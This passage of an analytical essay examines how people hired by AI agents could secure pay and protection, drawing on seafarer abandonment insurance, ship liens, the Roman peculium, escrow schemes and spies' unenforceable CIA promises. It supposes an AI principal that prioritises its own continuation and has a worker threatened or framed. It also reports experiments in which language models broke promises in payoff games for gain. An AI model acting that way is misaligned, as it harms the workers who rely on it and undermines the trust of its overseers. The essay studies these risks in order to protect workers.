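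| The operator | It keeps the profits and bears the losses when models change | Its legal name, court records and past workers, if it identifies itself |
| The platform | It loses commission if workers leave | Its own history and rules, and other workers' experiences |

The operator's reputation is usually the most useful one for a worker to check. A company that runs many copies of an AI and changes the model several times has a lasting interest in all of them, and it can't escape its record by retraining an AI. But the worker should confirm with the company, through contact details found independently, that the AI acts for it, because a fraudster could use a respected company's name.

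If the operator stays hidden, the worker may have to rely on the platform. A platform can require employers to prove who they are, link accounts that belong to the same owner, and ban that owner. But it may have an incentive to keep a customer who posts many jobs and cheats only a few workers. RentAHuman's workers can at least judge the site by what happened to other people on it, even when they know nothing about the account that posted a job.

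A good model helps, but its reputation is a poor substitute for the operator's, because thousands of operators may use the same model, and one can tell it to pay promptly while another tells it to reject every claim. No technical system yet gives workers a reliable way to link an agent to its operator. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) notes that research has not fully solved how to link an agent's user, its code and the party responsible for it in a way that others can verify.

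All of these reputations depend on cheated workers being able to complain. Friedman and Resnick assume a public record of everything each name has done, but they mention that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback, apparently because users feared getting negative feedback in return. A worker hired in secret has much more to fear, because publishing a complaint would reveal the job and possibly the worker's own part in something illegal. An anonymous rating from a new wallet would look just like a fake one, and the evidence that would make it convincing could also identify the worker.

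Even the patient AI principal with a weight of 0.9 has reason to pay only if there is at least a 44 percent chance that later workers will hear about its cheating. Secrecy can bring that chance close to zero. An employer may have honest reasons to ask for secrecy, but a worker who agrees to it should not rely on the employer's reputation, even if it looks good.

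## Abandoned ship crews: wages secured by insurance and by the ship

A worker who cannot check an employer's reputation needs some other assurance of being paid. Merchant seafarers have long had this problem. The company named in their contract may own one ship and nothing else, while the people who profit from the ship stay anonymous. If the ship starts losing money, they can stop paying wages, stop answering messages and leave the crew aboard in a foreign port. Maritime law therefore lets the crew claim money from an insurer and from the sale of the ship.

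The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), a worldwide federation of unions, counted 6,223 seafarers abandoned on 410 ships in 2025, up from 1,983 on 132 ships in 2023 (ITF, 2026). Employers owed the 2025 crews $25.8 million, or about $4,100 per seafarer, of which the federation had recovered $16.5 million. About 82 percent of the 2025 ships flew flags of convenience, meaning that the owner had registered the ship in another country, often one with light rules and no public record of ships' true owners. The federation estimates that about 30 percent of the world's merchant ships fly such flags.

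Two United Nations agencies, the International Labour Organization and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), keep a joint database of cases, whose totals differ slightly. According to Nautilus International (2026), a seafarers' union, the database listed 409 cases in 2025, affecting 6,264 seafarers on 364 ships, so some ships appeared more than once. *Dutzende Tote* (2026), a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX, gives more than 291 cases for 2026 by early December. The year may end below the record, though late reports will add to the count.

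### Insurance for four months' wages

Since 18 January 2017, the Maritime Labour Convention, an international treaty, has required shipowners to carry insurance or another financial guarantee for abandoned crews. The owner has abandoned a seafarer if any one of these is true:

- The owner fails to pay for the seafarer's journey home.
- The owner leaves the seafarer without necessary maintenance and support.
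- The owner otherwise cuts ties with the seafarer, which includes failing to pay wages for at least two months.

The insurance covers the journey home, essentials such as food and medical care, and up to four months of unpaid wages. *The effectiveness of the Maritime Labour Convention's financial security certificates* (Cheng, 2020) explains how a claim works. The ship must display a certificate with the insurer's contact details, usually in the crew's dining or rest area. The crew contact the insurer and send their contracts and pay records. The insurer checks that the certificate is valid and that the owner has failed to pay, sends the wages and arranges the journey home, then tries to recover the money from the owner. The crew can be paid without finding the owner or winning a lawsuit.

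Cheng argues that a cap of four months' wages is too low, because a crew that waits two months to qualify has already used half the cover. When the crew of the *Ao Hong Ma* had their ship arrested in Singapore, 23 of the 42 claimants were owed more than four months' wages. One was owed twelve months' wages, and insurance with this cap would have paid a third of that.

Sailors are paid monthly, but they often cannot limit their losses by quitting at the first missed payment. A crew cannot walk off a ship at sea, and ports require a minimum crew even on an idle ship. Cheng adds that some sailors stay because they are loyal or because the owner promises to pay them once the voyage earns money. Some owners threaten the sailors' families.

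The cover can also end when the crew needs it most, because an owner who can't pay wages may stop paying insurance premiums too. The insurer can then cancel the certificate by giving the country of registration at least 30 days' notice. An insurer for AI employers should also have to notify the workers, so that they can stop working before the cover ends.

Many abandoned ships have no cover. IMO's *Seafarer abandonment* reports that the guarantee was missing in 62 of 142 cases in 2023. BIMCO (2025), a shipping industry association, reports 144 of 310 cases for 2024, and Nautilus International reports 185 of 409 for 2025. The share stayed close to 45 percent while the number of cases nearly tripled.

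Uninsured ships are probably much rarer in the world fleet than among abandoned ships, since one group of insurers covers about 90 percent of ocean-going tonnage. Either insurance helps to prevent abandonment, or owners who are likely to abandon a crew tend not to buy it. BIMCO's *IMO LEG 114* (2026) reports the view of the IMO's Legal Committee that valid guarantees demonstrably improve outcomes and speed up cases, but this may be partly because owners with valid insurance have more money and are easier to reach.

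A certificate may also be fake. In July 2026, ITF's *Abandoned and unpaid* described six seafarers stuck on the *Lady Mina* in Las Palmas, Spain, with $68,000 in unpaid wages. The ship's wage-security papers appeared to be fraudulent. Its owner had also abandoned a crew on the ship in Algeria in 2024.

Even a real insurer may be slow. The rules, as EU Monitor reproduces them, require help "promptly upon request", without requiring the owner's consent. Yet a sailor on the *Eleen Armonia*, off Nigeria, told the ITF that an insurer offered to help in December 2025, when the crew had gone about six months without pay, but then said it was waiting for permission from the owner, who had not replied for a week.

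It can be hard to establish whether a crew has been paid. Abandoned Seafarers' *Mister Yunis abandoned in Tuzla, Türkiye (2025)* describes 11 crew members who were owed five months' wages. In March 2026 the captain wrote that everyone had been paid in full. Six days later the International Transport Workers' Federation reported that it had paid for the Indian crew members to go home without their wages, while two Ukrainians had been paid in full. India's shipping authority reported in July that the wages had been settled, but the case is still listed as disputed. A program holding money in escrow would have no way to determine which account was correct.

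### Arresting and selling the ship

If there is no insurance or it does not cover everything, the crew can claim against the ship itself. Unpaid wages create a maritime lien, a right to be paid out of the ship's value. The crew can ask a court where the ship is docked to arrest it, which stops it from leaving. The owner can free the ship by paying or by depositing security. Otherwise, the court can sell the ship and divide the proceeds among the people with claims on it.

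The lien stays with the ship if the owner sells it privately, so one shell company cannot escape the crew's claim by selling to another. It also ranks ahead of the bank's mortgage. Suppose a ship sells for $500,000, the arrest and sale cost $100,000, and the owner owes the crew $200,000 and the bank $1 million. The crew gets its full $200,000 and the bank gets the remaining $200,000.

A lien is worth little if the ship would sell for little. The crew's share is at most the sale price minus the costs of arrest and sale, which the court pays first. The *Lady Mina* is not seaworthy, and the ITF was helping its crew to start an arrest. If the costs came to $100,000, the crew would recover $50,000 of the $68,000 it is owed if the ship sold for $150,000, and nothing if it sold for $100,000 as scrap.

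A treaty on court sales of ships, in force since 17 February 2026, may raise sale prices somewhat, because buyers can bid more if they don't fear that an earlier creditor will seize the ship in another country. LISCR, which runs Liberia's ship registry, reports that the IMO's Legal Committee welcomed the greater legal certainty for buyers.

Having the ship arrested is a drastic step for a crew, because it stops the ship from earning the money that might have paid them. They may also need a local lawyer and permission to stay in the country. Cheng mentions a crew in the United Arab Emirates that waited 18 months for its wages. A union can help with the cost, but a person hired for a single errand is unlikely to belong to one.

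Insurers may have trouble using the lien. The Convention is meant to pass the seafarers' rights to an insurer that has paid them, but Cheng shows that countries such as Britain and Singapore have traditionally allowed this only with a court's prior consent. Without the lien, the insurer ranks behind the bank. In one English case, the bank claimed £59,424 from a ship worth £68,835, which left less than £10,000 for lower-ranking creditors. An insurer that expects to recover so little has to charge more for cover or choose its customers more carefully.

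By 1 January 2026, 163 of the 2025 cases (about 40 percent) had been resolved, meaning that the whole crew was home and had received all its pay. Crews abandoned late in the year had had little time to reach that point. The ITF doesn't say how much of the $16.5 million it recovered came through insurers and how much came from negotiating or arresting ships, so we can't tell from that total which remedy works better.

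### Injury and arrest at sea

Cheng notes that the Convention also requires a shipowner's insurance to cover whatever the employment contract promises for death or long-term disability caused by the work. Because the contract states the sum, the insurer and the family have less to argue about. An AI principal could similarly state the sum due for a serious injury and name the insurer that will pay it.

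Insurance and liens do little for a sailor in prison. Nautilus International reports that criminal groups increasingly hide illegal cargo on ships without the crew's knowledge, so innocent sailors risk arrest and prosecution. A worker who unknowingly buys fertiliser for a bomb plot on an AI's instructions is in much the same position. The IMO and the International Labour Organization published guidelines in 2024 on the fair treatment of detained seafarers, but LISCR reports that serious cases have continued, including long imprisonment without a fair trial.

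### The Roman peculium and its digital version

An AI principal has no ship to sell, so a worker would need a claim on something else. Roman law dealt with a similar problem when slaves did business for their owners. Slaves were people, but the law treated them as property, and a creditor could not sue them. An owner could let a slave manage a peculium, a fund of money or goods that legally remained the owner's. If the slave didn't pay a debt, the creditor could sue the owner for up to the value of the peculium.

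Suppose a slave with a peculium of 300 owed a merchant 500. The merchant could recover at most 300, or 200 if the slave also owed the owner 100, because the owner could deduct that debt first. Creditors were thus in a weaker position than a ship's crew, whose wages are paid before the bank's mortgage. But if the owner knew that the slave was trading with the peculium, creditors could bring a different legal action that made the owner share the trading assets with them instead of being paid first.

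In *The Laws of Robots* (2013), the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo proposed a "digital peculium", a fund to meet the obligations a robot took on. People who dealt with the robot would know there was money to claim, and its owner would not risk ruin because of its decisions.

Capping a company's liability at the value of a digital peculium would hurt workers who can already claim against a solvent company. Under Roman law, an owner who appointed a slave to run a shop or command a ship was liable for all the debts of that business, even those exceeding the peculium. Andon Labs put Luna in charge of a shop, and American law would generally hold the company to the contracts Luna makes. A digital peculium of $10,000 that also capped the company's liability would therefore leave the shop's painters worse off. The fund is more useful to a worker who can't find any owner.

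A peculium also differs from escrow because a single fund has to cover many debts. If an AI principal has a fund of 1,000 and owes 15 workers 100 each, it is 500 short. In an ordinary claim on a Roman peculium, whoever won judgment first was paid first, so the first ten workers could have taken everything. Equal shares would give each worker about 67. A worker considering a job would need to know how much is in the fund and how much the AI already owes.

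### Escrow, collateral and an underwriter

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, April 2026) proposes combining a fund of this kind with insurance. Its Agentic Risk Standard is a set of rules for holding and paying out money when someone uses an AI agent, and it mainly protects the agents' customers.

In the paper's example, a customer named Andy wants an AI agent to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars. His $2 fee goes into escrow, and the agent receives it only if the exchange succeeds. But the agent also needs the $10 before anyone can check its work. An underwriter, which takes on risk for a price, offers to insure the $10 for a 20-cent premium if the agent's side deposits $1 as collateral. If the agent loses the money in a way the policy covers, the underwriter reimburses Andy and the agent's side forfeits the collateral.

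Write M for the money at risk, p for the estimated chance of losing it, s for the share that the provider deposits as collateral, and λ for the underwriter's markup. The premium is

p(1 − s)M(1 + λ).

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15 percent. When the underwriter estimated risks perfectly and added no markup, customers' losses fell by 61 percent, but the underwriter became insolvent. It stayed solvent with a markup of 10 percent. With a markup of 100 percent, customers bought cover for only about 13 percent of jobs, and their losses fell by only 24 percent. The researchers chose how everyone in the simulation behaved, so these figures illustrate the tradeoff between protecting customers and keeping the underwriter solvent, but do not predict a real market.

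A person hired by an AI would be the provider under these rules. Escrow would protect the worker's fee, but the underwriting would protect the AI principal's money against the worker, who might have to post the collateral. To protect workers, someone would have to write a policy that insures them against unpaid wages and injuries.

In the photography errand, suppose an underwriter thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the AI principal won't pay the 100. With no collateral and a 25 percent markup, cover would cost

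0.2 × 100 × 1.25 = 25,

which is the AI principal's whole gain from the errand. If it deposited 80 as collateral, the premium would fall to 5. If it deposited the full 100, there would be nothing left to insure, and the arrangement would be escrow. Accident cover would also cost 25 at this markup, since the accident in the earlier example costs 20 on average. The AI principal could not afford both without a deposit.

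### What a worker could seize

A ship is good security for unpaid wages because it is hard to hide, has to enter ports and is usually worth something to other buyers. Most of what an AI system uses is less suitable. If a court seized a copy of the model, the operator could run another, and the model may belong to its developer or be free to download. The servers usually belong to a cloud company.

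The law could let a worker claim unpaid wages against a server no matter who owns it, as a crew can claim against a ship that has changed owners. Cloud companies would then have a reason to demand deposits from customers whose AI systems hire people. But shutting down a server that many other customers use would be grossly disproportionate to an unpaid wage of 100.

Money is the most practical asset to secure wages against. A hiring platform that holds an AI employer's balance could freeze it when a worker complains, and could delay withdrawals for 30 days so that the AI cannot empty the account before the worker does so. Workers should have a claim on the balance ahead of the operator and its lenders, as a ship's crew has on the ship. But an unscrupulous employer has a strong incentive to keep the balance small.

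### Who would insure an unknown AI, and who would make it buy cover?

Marine insurers usually offer the wage guarantee to their own members, whose finances they can judge. An underwriter knows much less about an AI principal with no visible owner and no history. In the simulation by Hua and colleagues, an underwriter that assumed every risk was zero lost almost 50 times as much as one with perfect estimates. A cautious underwriter would demand a deposit close to the full amount insured, or a guarantee from a company it could sue.

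Wages are also harder to insure when the employers are copies of one AI, because a single fault could stop them all from paying. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 wages of 100 each, and each wage has a 5 percent chance of going unpaid. The insurer's average loss is 5,000. If the failures are independent, it will almost never pay more than 8,000. But if all 1,000 employers run on the same model and fail together, it faces a 5 percent chance of paying 100,000. It would need far more capital to cover that risk, even though its average loss is the same.

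Someone also has to require the insurance. A ship's country of registration is supposed to do so, and inspectors in foreign ports can detain ships that break the rules, yet nearly half of abandoned crews still have no guarantee. Port inspectors can't check an AI principal, so hiring platforms and payment companies would have to. A platform could refuse a job until it had confirmed the policy directly with the insurer, because a certificate supplied by the employer might be as worthless as the *Lady Mina*'s. To avoid the rule, an AI principal could recruit by email or use a platform in another country, much as a shipowner chooses a convenient country of registration.

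Inspectors can recognize a ship after it changes its name because its IMO number stays with the hull. The number lets a record link the *Lady Mina* in Las Palmas to the earlier case in Algeria. In September 2025, India's shipping authority announced action against 86 ships connected with repeated abandonment, including a ban on recruiting Indian crews for them. An AI agent can register again under a new number, so a blacklist would have to name its operator.

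### Forfeiting money that an AI does not value

An AI principal that cares only about finishing its current task may have no use for money left over afterwards. If so, the threat of losing its collateral would not deter it, however much it had deposited.

Such a system also has less reason to withhold a worker's wage. It might still fail to pay because it forgot the promise or spent the money on the task. A deposit it cannot spend would cover the wage in either case, just as selling a ship can pay the crew even if the owner does not care about losing it.

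A promise not to harm the worker is harder to secure this way. Suppose the AI's top priority is to keep running, and a worker has learned something that could lead the operator to shut it down. Losing a deposit of 20,000 might not deter the AI from having the worker threatened or framed for a crime. An insurer could pay for a lawyer or a move to another city, if the policy covered deliberate harm by the AI and the worker could prove who was responsible.

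## Spies' claims against the US government: promises of protection no court enforces

Unlike an abandoned ship's crew, who can ask a court to sell the ship, people who spy for the United States have no remedy in court, even if the government plainly breaks its word. The US Supreme Court held in *Tenet v. Doe* (2005) that judges must dismiss any claim that depends on proving a secret espionage agreement.

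The plaintiffs were a husband and wife who sued as John and Jane Doe. By their account, John was a senior diplomat for a country hostile to the United States. They wanted to defect, but CIA officers persuaded them to stay at their posts and spy. In return, the CIA promised to bring them to the United States and ensure their "financial and personal security for life". They spied for years, then defected and received new names, American citizenship and a living allowance.

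The CIA also helped John find a job. It reduced the allowance as his salary rose, and he eventually agreed to go without it while he was working. In 1997 he lost the job after a merger. The CIA restricted the kinds of work he could do and he could not find another job, so the couple asked for support again. They said the CIA first wrote that it no longer had the money, and later told them the benefits they had already received were adequate for their services.

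The government neither confirmed nor denied any of this, so outsiders can't tell whether the CIA made the promise or how it was worded. A CIA official did say that no regulation required lifetime support for people admitted under the immigration program the Does cited.

The Does argued that the CIA had denied them a fair procedure and could not go back on a promise they had relied on. They did not sue for breach of contract. Two lower courts let the case proceed, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. To win on either argument, the Does would have had to prove that they had spied for the CIA, which the rule is meant to keep secret.

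### Lincoln's unpaid spy

The rule dates from 1876. In July 1861 William Lloyd agreed with President Lincoln to go behind Confederate lines and report on troops and forts for $200 a month. He stayed for the whole Civil War, which would have earned him about $9,000. A lower court found that the government had repaid only his expenses. The broken promise to Lloyd is the best documented in this area of law, because a court examined the facts before the rule existed.

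When the administrator of Lloyd's estate sued, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Totten, Administrator, v. United States* that Lincoln had the authority to make the contract and could lawfully have paid Lloyd from a fund under his control. But it held that courts could not hear the claim. The Court reasoned that both sides must have understood that they were to stay silent forever, so suing would break the contract, and that if spies could sue over their pay, the details of their missions might come out. A spy therefore had to accept whatever the officials in charge of the fund chose to pay.

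The Does argued that courts now had better ways to keep secrets, such as excluding sensitive evidence at the government's request or holding hearings in private. The justices replied in 2005 that even a small risk of exposure could scare off informants. They also feared "graymail", in which someone sues so that the CIA will settle rather than risk revealing an operation. And if the government claimed secrecy in some cases but not others, it might reveal who had worked for it. Employees whom the CIA openly acknowledges can still sue it, for example over discrimination.

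These are serious reasons, since exposing one spy can endanger others. But the rule also protects a government that has no secret to keep and only wants to save money. Justice Stevens, who joined the decision, wrote that Congress could change the rule, and that enforcing some of these promises, with safeguards for secrets, might serve the national interest.

A private company can't use this rule to avoid paying wages, even if it swore its workers to secrecy. But if an intelligence agency ran an AI principal, the spies it recruited would probably have no more chance in court than the Does.

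### Why people spy anyway

Stansfield Turner, a former CIA director, wrote that people spy for money, ideology, a grudge, adventure, or friendship with the CIA officer who recruits them. Government lawyers quoted him in the Department of Justice's brief in *Tenet v. Doe*. Someone with a motive other than money may not need to believe the CIA's promises. In the photography errand, suppose the worker also has a personal reason to go, worth b. If p is the chance of payment, accepting is worthwhile when

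100p + b > 40.

Someone with a reason worth more than 40 would make the trip for an employer that never paid.

Schectman and Sharafedin (2022), two Reuters journalists, interviewed six Iranians whom Iran had jailed for espionage. Several had motives of this kind. Gholamreza Hosseini, an engineer, wrote to the CIA through its public website in 2007, furious that firms linked to the security forces were taking most of the profit from his work. Mohammad Aghaei wanted American help for Iranian dissidents. Another, a travel agent, never volunteered. After he won a US green card in the visa lottery, someone he took for a consular officer began asking him about Iran's aviation and defense industries. He broke off contact, but Iran later imprisoned him for seven years.

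All six acknowledged that the CIA had never firmly promised to help if Iran caught them, but they had expected help and received none. Their cases are therefore not evidence that the CIA broke firm promises. Reuters could not confirm every detail, and the CIA declined to discuss the cases but said it worked as hard as possible to protect its sources. The sample is also one-sided, because a spy whom the CIA has safely resettled has good reason not to talk to a journalist.

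Most people who take errands from an AI want the money, so they have more reason than these men to ask whether it will pay, though a worker who shares the AI's apparent cause may forget to.

### What spies have instead of a court

The government's lawyers argued in *Tenet v. Doe* that spies still had some protection because they could negotiate for payment in advance or complain to the CIA's inspector general, and because the CIA had an obvious incentive to keep a reputation for honoring its commitments.

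There is some evidence that the CIA acts on this incentive. Former officers told Schectman and Sharafedin that the agency sometimes finds an executed spy's spouse or child years later and offers them a million dollars and a medal. The dead spy can do nothing more for the CIA, so it may be acting out of loyalty or to protect its reputation. But the CIA does this in secret and only for the most valuable spies, so few potential recruits can learn from it.

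Secrecy also makes future recruits less likely to hear about a refusal. Suppose the CIA could save $600,000 by refusing to support someone for 20 years at $30,000 a year, and future recruits had a one-in-ten chance of hearing about it. If reputation were its only reason to pay, the CIA would pay only if the recruits it stood to lose were worth more than $6 million to it. And someone as angry as Hosseini might volunteer even after hearing about the refusal.

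The CIA needed recruits but was not careful with the ones it had. It gave Hosseini a football news website with a hidden messaging window that anyone could detect by looking at the page's code. Researchers found more than 350 such sites, many with consecutive internet addresses, so discovering one could lead to the others. Citizen Lab's *Statement on the fatal flaws found in a defunct CIA covert communications system* confirms that the website network was fatally insecure. An earlier group of informants in Iran may have had a similar problem. According to Richard Perle, a former Pentagon adviser quoted in the Los Angeles Times (2005), the CIA pressed them to report more often without improving their communications, and Iran then wiped out almost the whole informant network. Former CIA officials confirmed parts of his account.

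A government can have a good reputation for keeping secrets without having one for helping people in trouble. When the US Supreme Court heard *United States v. Zubaydah*, a government lawyer said that covert partnerships depend on partners trusting the United States to keep them confidential. The CIA can maintain that trust by saying nothing when a spy is imprisoned, which is also easier than helping the spy.

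Personal ties to a handler seem to affect what spies expect more than what they get. When Hosseini mentioned that he was missing his daughter's third birthday, a CIA officer bought him a teddy bear for her. "I felt that I had joined the team," he said. But the CIA replaced his first handler, and in 2009 another officer told him the agency no longer wanted the information on Iran's power grid that he had spent months collecting. Handlers may be sincere, but they change jobs and don't control the budget. A friendly AI recruiter has the same limitation if another instance decides whether to pay for a lawyer.

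Payment in advance is more reliable, at least for the money. At 3 percent interest, a single payment of about $588,000 would fund $30,000 a year for 30 years. But the CIA has reason to resist paying in advance, because some informants invent their information and it can't sue them to recover the money. A spy with a large unexplained sum may also attract attention. Money paid in advance may not protect a spy, either. The $2,000 Aghaei received for travel didn't help him during his almost six years in prison.

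The Does appealed within the CIA, to its director and to a panel of former agency officials, and lost both times. They said the CIA had not told them how its appeals process worked. Everyone who judged their claim worked or had worked for the CIA, though the losses don't prove that the review was unfair, since the evidence is secret.

### Payments to the families of al-Qaeda in Iraq's dead and prisoners

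Al-Qaeda in Iraq, the insurgent group that later became Islamic State, also made promises that no court would enforce. American forces captured many of its payroll records. In *Insurgent Compensation*, Bahney, Iyengar and colleagues (2013) analyzed 3,799 payments to at least 2,080 people in three Iraqi provinces in 2006 and 2007.

The group's written rules set a fighter's pay at 60,000 dinars a month, about $41, plus 30,000 for each dependent. A man with a wife and three children would receive 180,000 dinars, about $123. The rules also continued wages if a fighter was killed or captured. Actual payments varied, and average salaries in the three provinces were between 93,000 and 98,000 dinars.

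Al-Qaeda in Iraq paid its members poorly. An earlier study by Bahney and others, quoted in Marron's *The Economics of Al-Qaeda in Iraq* (2010), found that members' households received an average of $1,331 a year from the group, while ordinary households in Anbar province had $6,177. Members were also nearly 50 times as likely to die violently in a given year. The group's support for families was a form of insurance that ordinary households lacked, but it did not make up for the low pay and the danger.

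The group did spend heavily on these families. The *Online Appendix for "Insurgent Compensation"* lists 905 payments for active fighters and 713 for members who had been killed, detained or wounded, among records that gave a member's status. So 44 percent of these payments were for people who, in most cases, could no longer fight.

Bahney and colleagues suggest that the payments may have built loyalty by showing that leaders would spend money on families instead of attacks. A fighter who sees a dead comrade's widow receive her money each month learns how the leaders treat people who can do nothing more for them. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that the leaders are reliable, and pay such families 95 percent of the time, or unreliable, and pay half the time. After he has seen five payments out of five, the probability that they are reliable rises from 50 to 96 percent:

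0.95⁵ / (0.95⁵ + 0.5⁵) ≈ 0.96.

A speech about loyalty would be much weaker evidence, because unreliable leaders could give the same speech.

The records don't show how many fighters knew about the payments or joined because of them. The low wages may also have discouraged people who wanted only money. And a record of paying families is little evidence of what happens when the money runs out. A group that kept 1,000 fighters in the field and lost 50 a month would have 800 families to support after 16 months, about the share found in the records. Bahney and colleagues note that payments to prisoners' families also came to take up a large part of the Provisional IRA's budget. They doubt that members of al-Qaeda in Iraq could fully believe in lifelong support, since rival groups were competing for power. RAND's *Declassified Documents Provide Insight into Origins of the Islamic State* (2016)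 confirms that the group's successor missed or delayed salaries when under great pressure.

An AI principal could also support injured or imprisoned workers and let others see it do so. A fighter might personally know the widow who receives support, but someone hired online would probably see only a name and a message of thanks, which the AI could have invented. To check, the worker would need to speak to the family or to a lawyer who had received the money.

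### Protection cannot be deposited

One payment settles a wage, but protection may require a lawyer, a safe place to live or help from someone with influence, possibly for years. A custodian can hold money for these things, but it can't set aside a lawyer's work in advance or guarantee that an address will stay secret.

The promiser also has to keep choosing to help. If it honors its promise in 99 months out of 100, and each month is independent, the chance that it does so every month for ten years is

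0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 0.30.

One missed month of an allowance may be only an inconvenience, but one month without protection can be fatal.

Workers also tend to need the promised help when they have least to offer in return. Hosseini was valuable to the CIA while he could visit nuclear and military sites. After his arrest he could supply nothing, and contacting him carried risks. Former officials told Reuters that a released prisoner might have become a double agent, or that Iran might be watching him, so leaving him alone could be safest for him too. That may well be true, but a spy who hears nothing can't tell whether the CIA is being careful or doesn't care.

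Hosseini could ask for help by calling a secret phone number from outside Iran or by going to the security officer at any American consulate. But by the time he left prison in 2019, after nearly ten years, he had forgotten the number and was afraid to be seen entering a consulate. He now supports his family on less than $250 a month, a tenth of what he used to earn. A worker who relies on an AI for protection should likewise ask how to reach it from a police station without a phone or password.

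The CIA also rations its help. Former officers said it protects spies according to how valuable it thinks they are, and almost never fully explains this to them. It can offer only about 100 visas a year to spies worldwide. An AI principal with hundreds of workers might ration its help the same way, and a worker who had done one errand would probably rank low.

Some kinds of protection can be given permanently. The Does lost their allowance but kept their American citizenship, because the CIA could not revoke it at will. Similarly, a worker facing a known danger is safer moving to another city before the job than relying on a promise of help with moving afterwards. Protecting workers in advance doesn't work against dangers that nobody foresees, or when the job requires the worker to stay where the danger is.

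### The worker is the one the police can reach

If an AI hires someone for a task that turns out to be criminal, the police can arrest the worker but not the AI. Krook places hired people at the bottom of a chain that may include a developer, a user and several AI agents. Under English law, someone who plans a crime or encourages another person to commit it can be as guilty as the person who commits it, so a human organizer could be tried alongside the worker. If the organizer is an AI, it can't be tried, and the user and developer may say that they could not have foreseen what it would do.

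Even a worker the AI deceived about the task may spend months under investigation. Krook's proposed reforms could make the worker's position harder. They would make users and workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, without proof that they intended harm. This would give workers a good reason to refuse suspicious jobs. But it would put much of the burden on the person who usually knows least about the plan, so it would be fair only if workers could see the warning signs in the task itself.

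An AI principal might promise to keep the worker out of prison. Courts will not enforce a promise to hide a suspect, destroy evidence or silence a witness, even against a solvent company that signed the contract, and making such a promise can itself be a crime. A promise to pay for a lawyer is usually lawful, but a court may refuse to enforce it if the worker knew beforehand that the job was a crime.

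A prosecutor can make a more believable promise to a worker who agrees to testify in return for a lighter charge, because American courts hold prosecutors to their plea agreements. But testimony against an AI that nobody can prosecute may be of little use to the prosecutor unless it leads to the operator.

### A worker who can testify

If a worker's testimony could harm the employer, the employer has a reason to look after the worker, but also a reason to silence them. Suppose the testimony would cost the employer 50,000, and the employer cares only about its own losses. It can abandon the worker, spend 15,000 on a good lawyer, or spend 2,000 on threats.

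| Employer's choice | Chance that the worker testifies | Employer's expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon the worker | 60% | 30,000 |
| Pay for a lawyer | 10% | 20,000 |
| Threaten the worker | 20% | 12,000 |

Paying for a lawyer costs the employer less than abandoning the worker, but threatening the worker costs even less. The worker can deter threats by leaving a full statement with an independent lawyer, who will give it to the police if anyone makes them. If threats then raise the chance of testimony to 90 percent, they cost the employer 47,000 on average, and paying for the worker's defense becomes its cheapest choice. The statement deters the employer only if the employer knows it exists.

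The statement works like a bond that the worker holds. Spies had similar leverage over the CIA through graymail, the threat to reveal secrets in a lawsuit, until the Supreme Court barred their lawsuits. For a worker with such a statement, demanding money in return for silence can be blackmail.

If testimony would cost the employer only 2,000, because the AI has no visible owner and can continue under another name, abandoning the worker costs it 1,200 on average. Threats would cost 2,400 and providing a lawyer 15,200, so the AI has little reason to threaten the worker and no reason to help.

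A lawyer paid by the AI may also have a conflict of interest, because the worker's best option may be to testify against the AI or its operator. American professional rules allow someone else to pay a client's lawyer only if the client agrees and the payer does not interfere with the lawyer's judgment. The worker should therefore choose the lawyer, and the AI should pay the fee before the job begins so that it cannot stop paying if the lawyer recommends a deal with the prosecutor.

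## Experiments on whether language models keep promises and whether people trust them

A worker who can't sue an AI employer, claim a deposit from it or release evidence that could hurt it can rely only on the AI's disposition to keep its promises. Researchers can study that disposition more easily in an AI than in a spy agency, because they can give the same model the same choice thousands of times. Some recent experiments gave language models a chance to gain by breaking a promise, and others measured how much people entrust to an AI.

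### Promises that the researchers assigned

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six games, mostly with three to five players. The prompt explained the payoffs, listed what the model and the other players had publicly announced, and asked what the model would actually do. The researchers chose the model's announcement. The instructions included the line "Your goal is to maximize your final payout", but no money changed hands. The researchers report 1,347 scenarios. They ran each one five times per model and used the most common answer.

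On average, the models broke the announced promise in 56.6 percent of scenarios, with rates ranging from 29.4 percent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Many of these broken promises hurt nobody. The models broke their promise 72.9 percent of the time when they could profit without making the group worse off, and 38.4 percent of the time when the profit came at the group's expense, which is closer to withholding a wage.

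One of the games resembles an unpaid debt. Each player has five tokens and announces how many they will put into a common pool, which grows by half before everyone shares it equally. With three players, a contributor gets back half of each token, so a player who promises all five and gives nothing gains 2.5 tokens by breaking the promise. With five players, the gain is 3.5. Shi and colleagues' results for different group sizes therefore give some idea of how the gain from breaking a promise affects whether players keep it, though they were not trying to test this.

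| Model | Promises broken, three players | Promises broken, five players |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B | 83% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83% | 82% |
| GPT-5-nano | 50% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 48% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 36% | 21% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0% | 0% |

The temptation rose by 40 percent, but the average over all nine models fell from 56 to 54 percent. GPT-5's figure of 83 percent means that it broke every promise to contribute something. In the remaining sixth of the scenarios, it had promised to contribute nothing, and a player who wants to keep everything has no reason to break that promise.

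Shi and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.1, read the written reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. For most models, the reasoning usually showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. Unlike Luna, the shop manager that lost track of its own handbook, these models can't have forgotten, because the prompt had just repeated the announcement. They seem to have worked out the best payoff without giving the promise any weight. An AI employer that reasons this way could leave a worker unpaid without deciding to cheat.

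### Promises that the models made themselves

A model might take a promise more seriously if it made the promise itself. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 write their own promises. The models played the same six games in groups of five for ten rounds, and the researchers repeated each set-up 20 times. In each round, each model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose what to do. Every model saw the results before the next round. The points were again imaginary, and the prompt again told the models to maximize their outcome.

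In one game, five diners split a bill equally. Each gets a payoff of 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. If one diner orders the expensive dish while the others order the cheap one, that diner gets 6.8 and the others get 1.8 each. A diner who promised to order the cheap dish therefore gets 3.8 more by breaking the promise when the others order the cheap dish.

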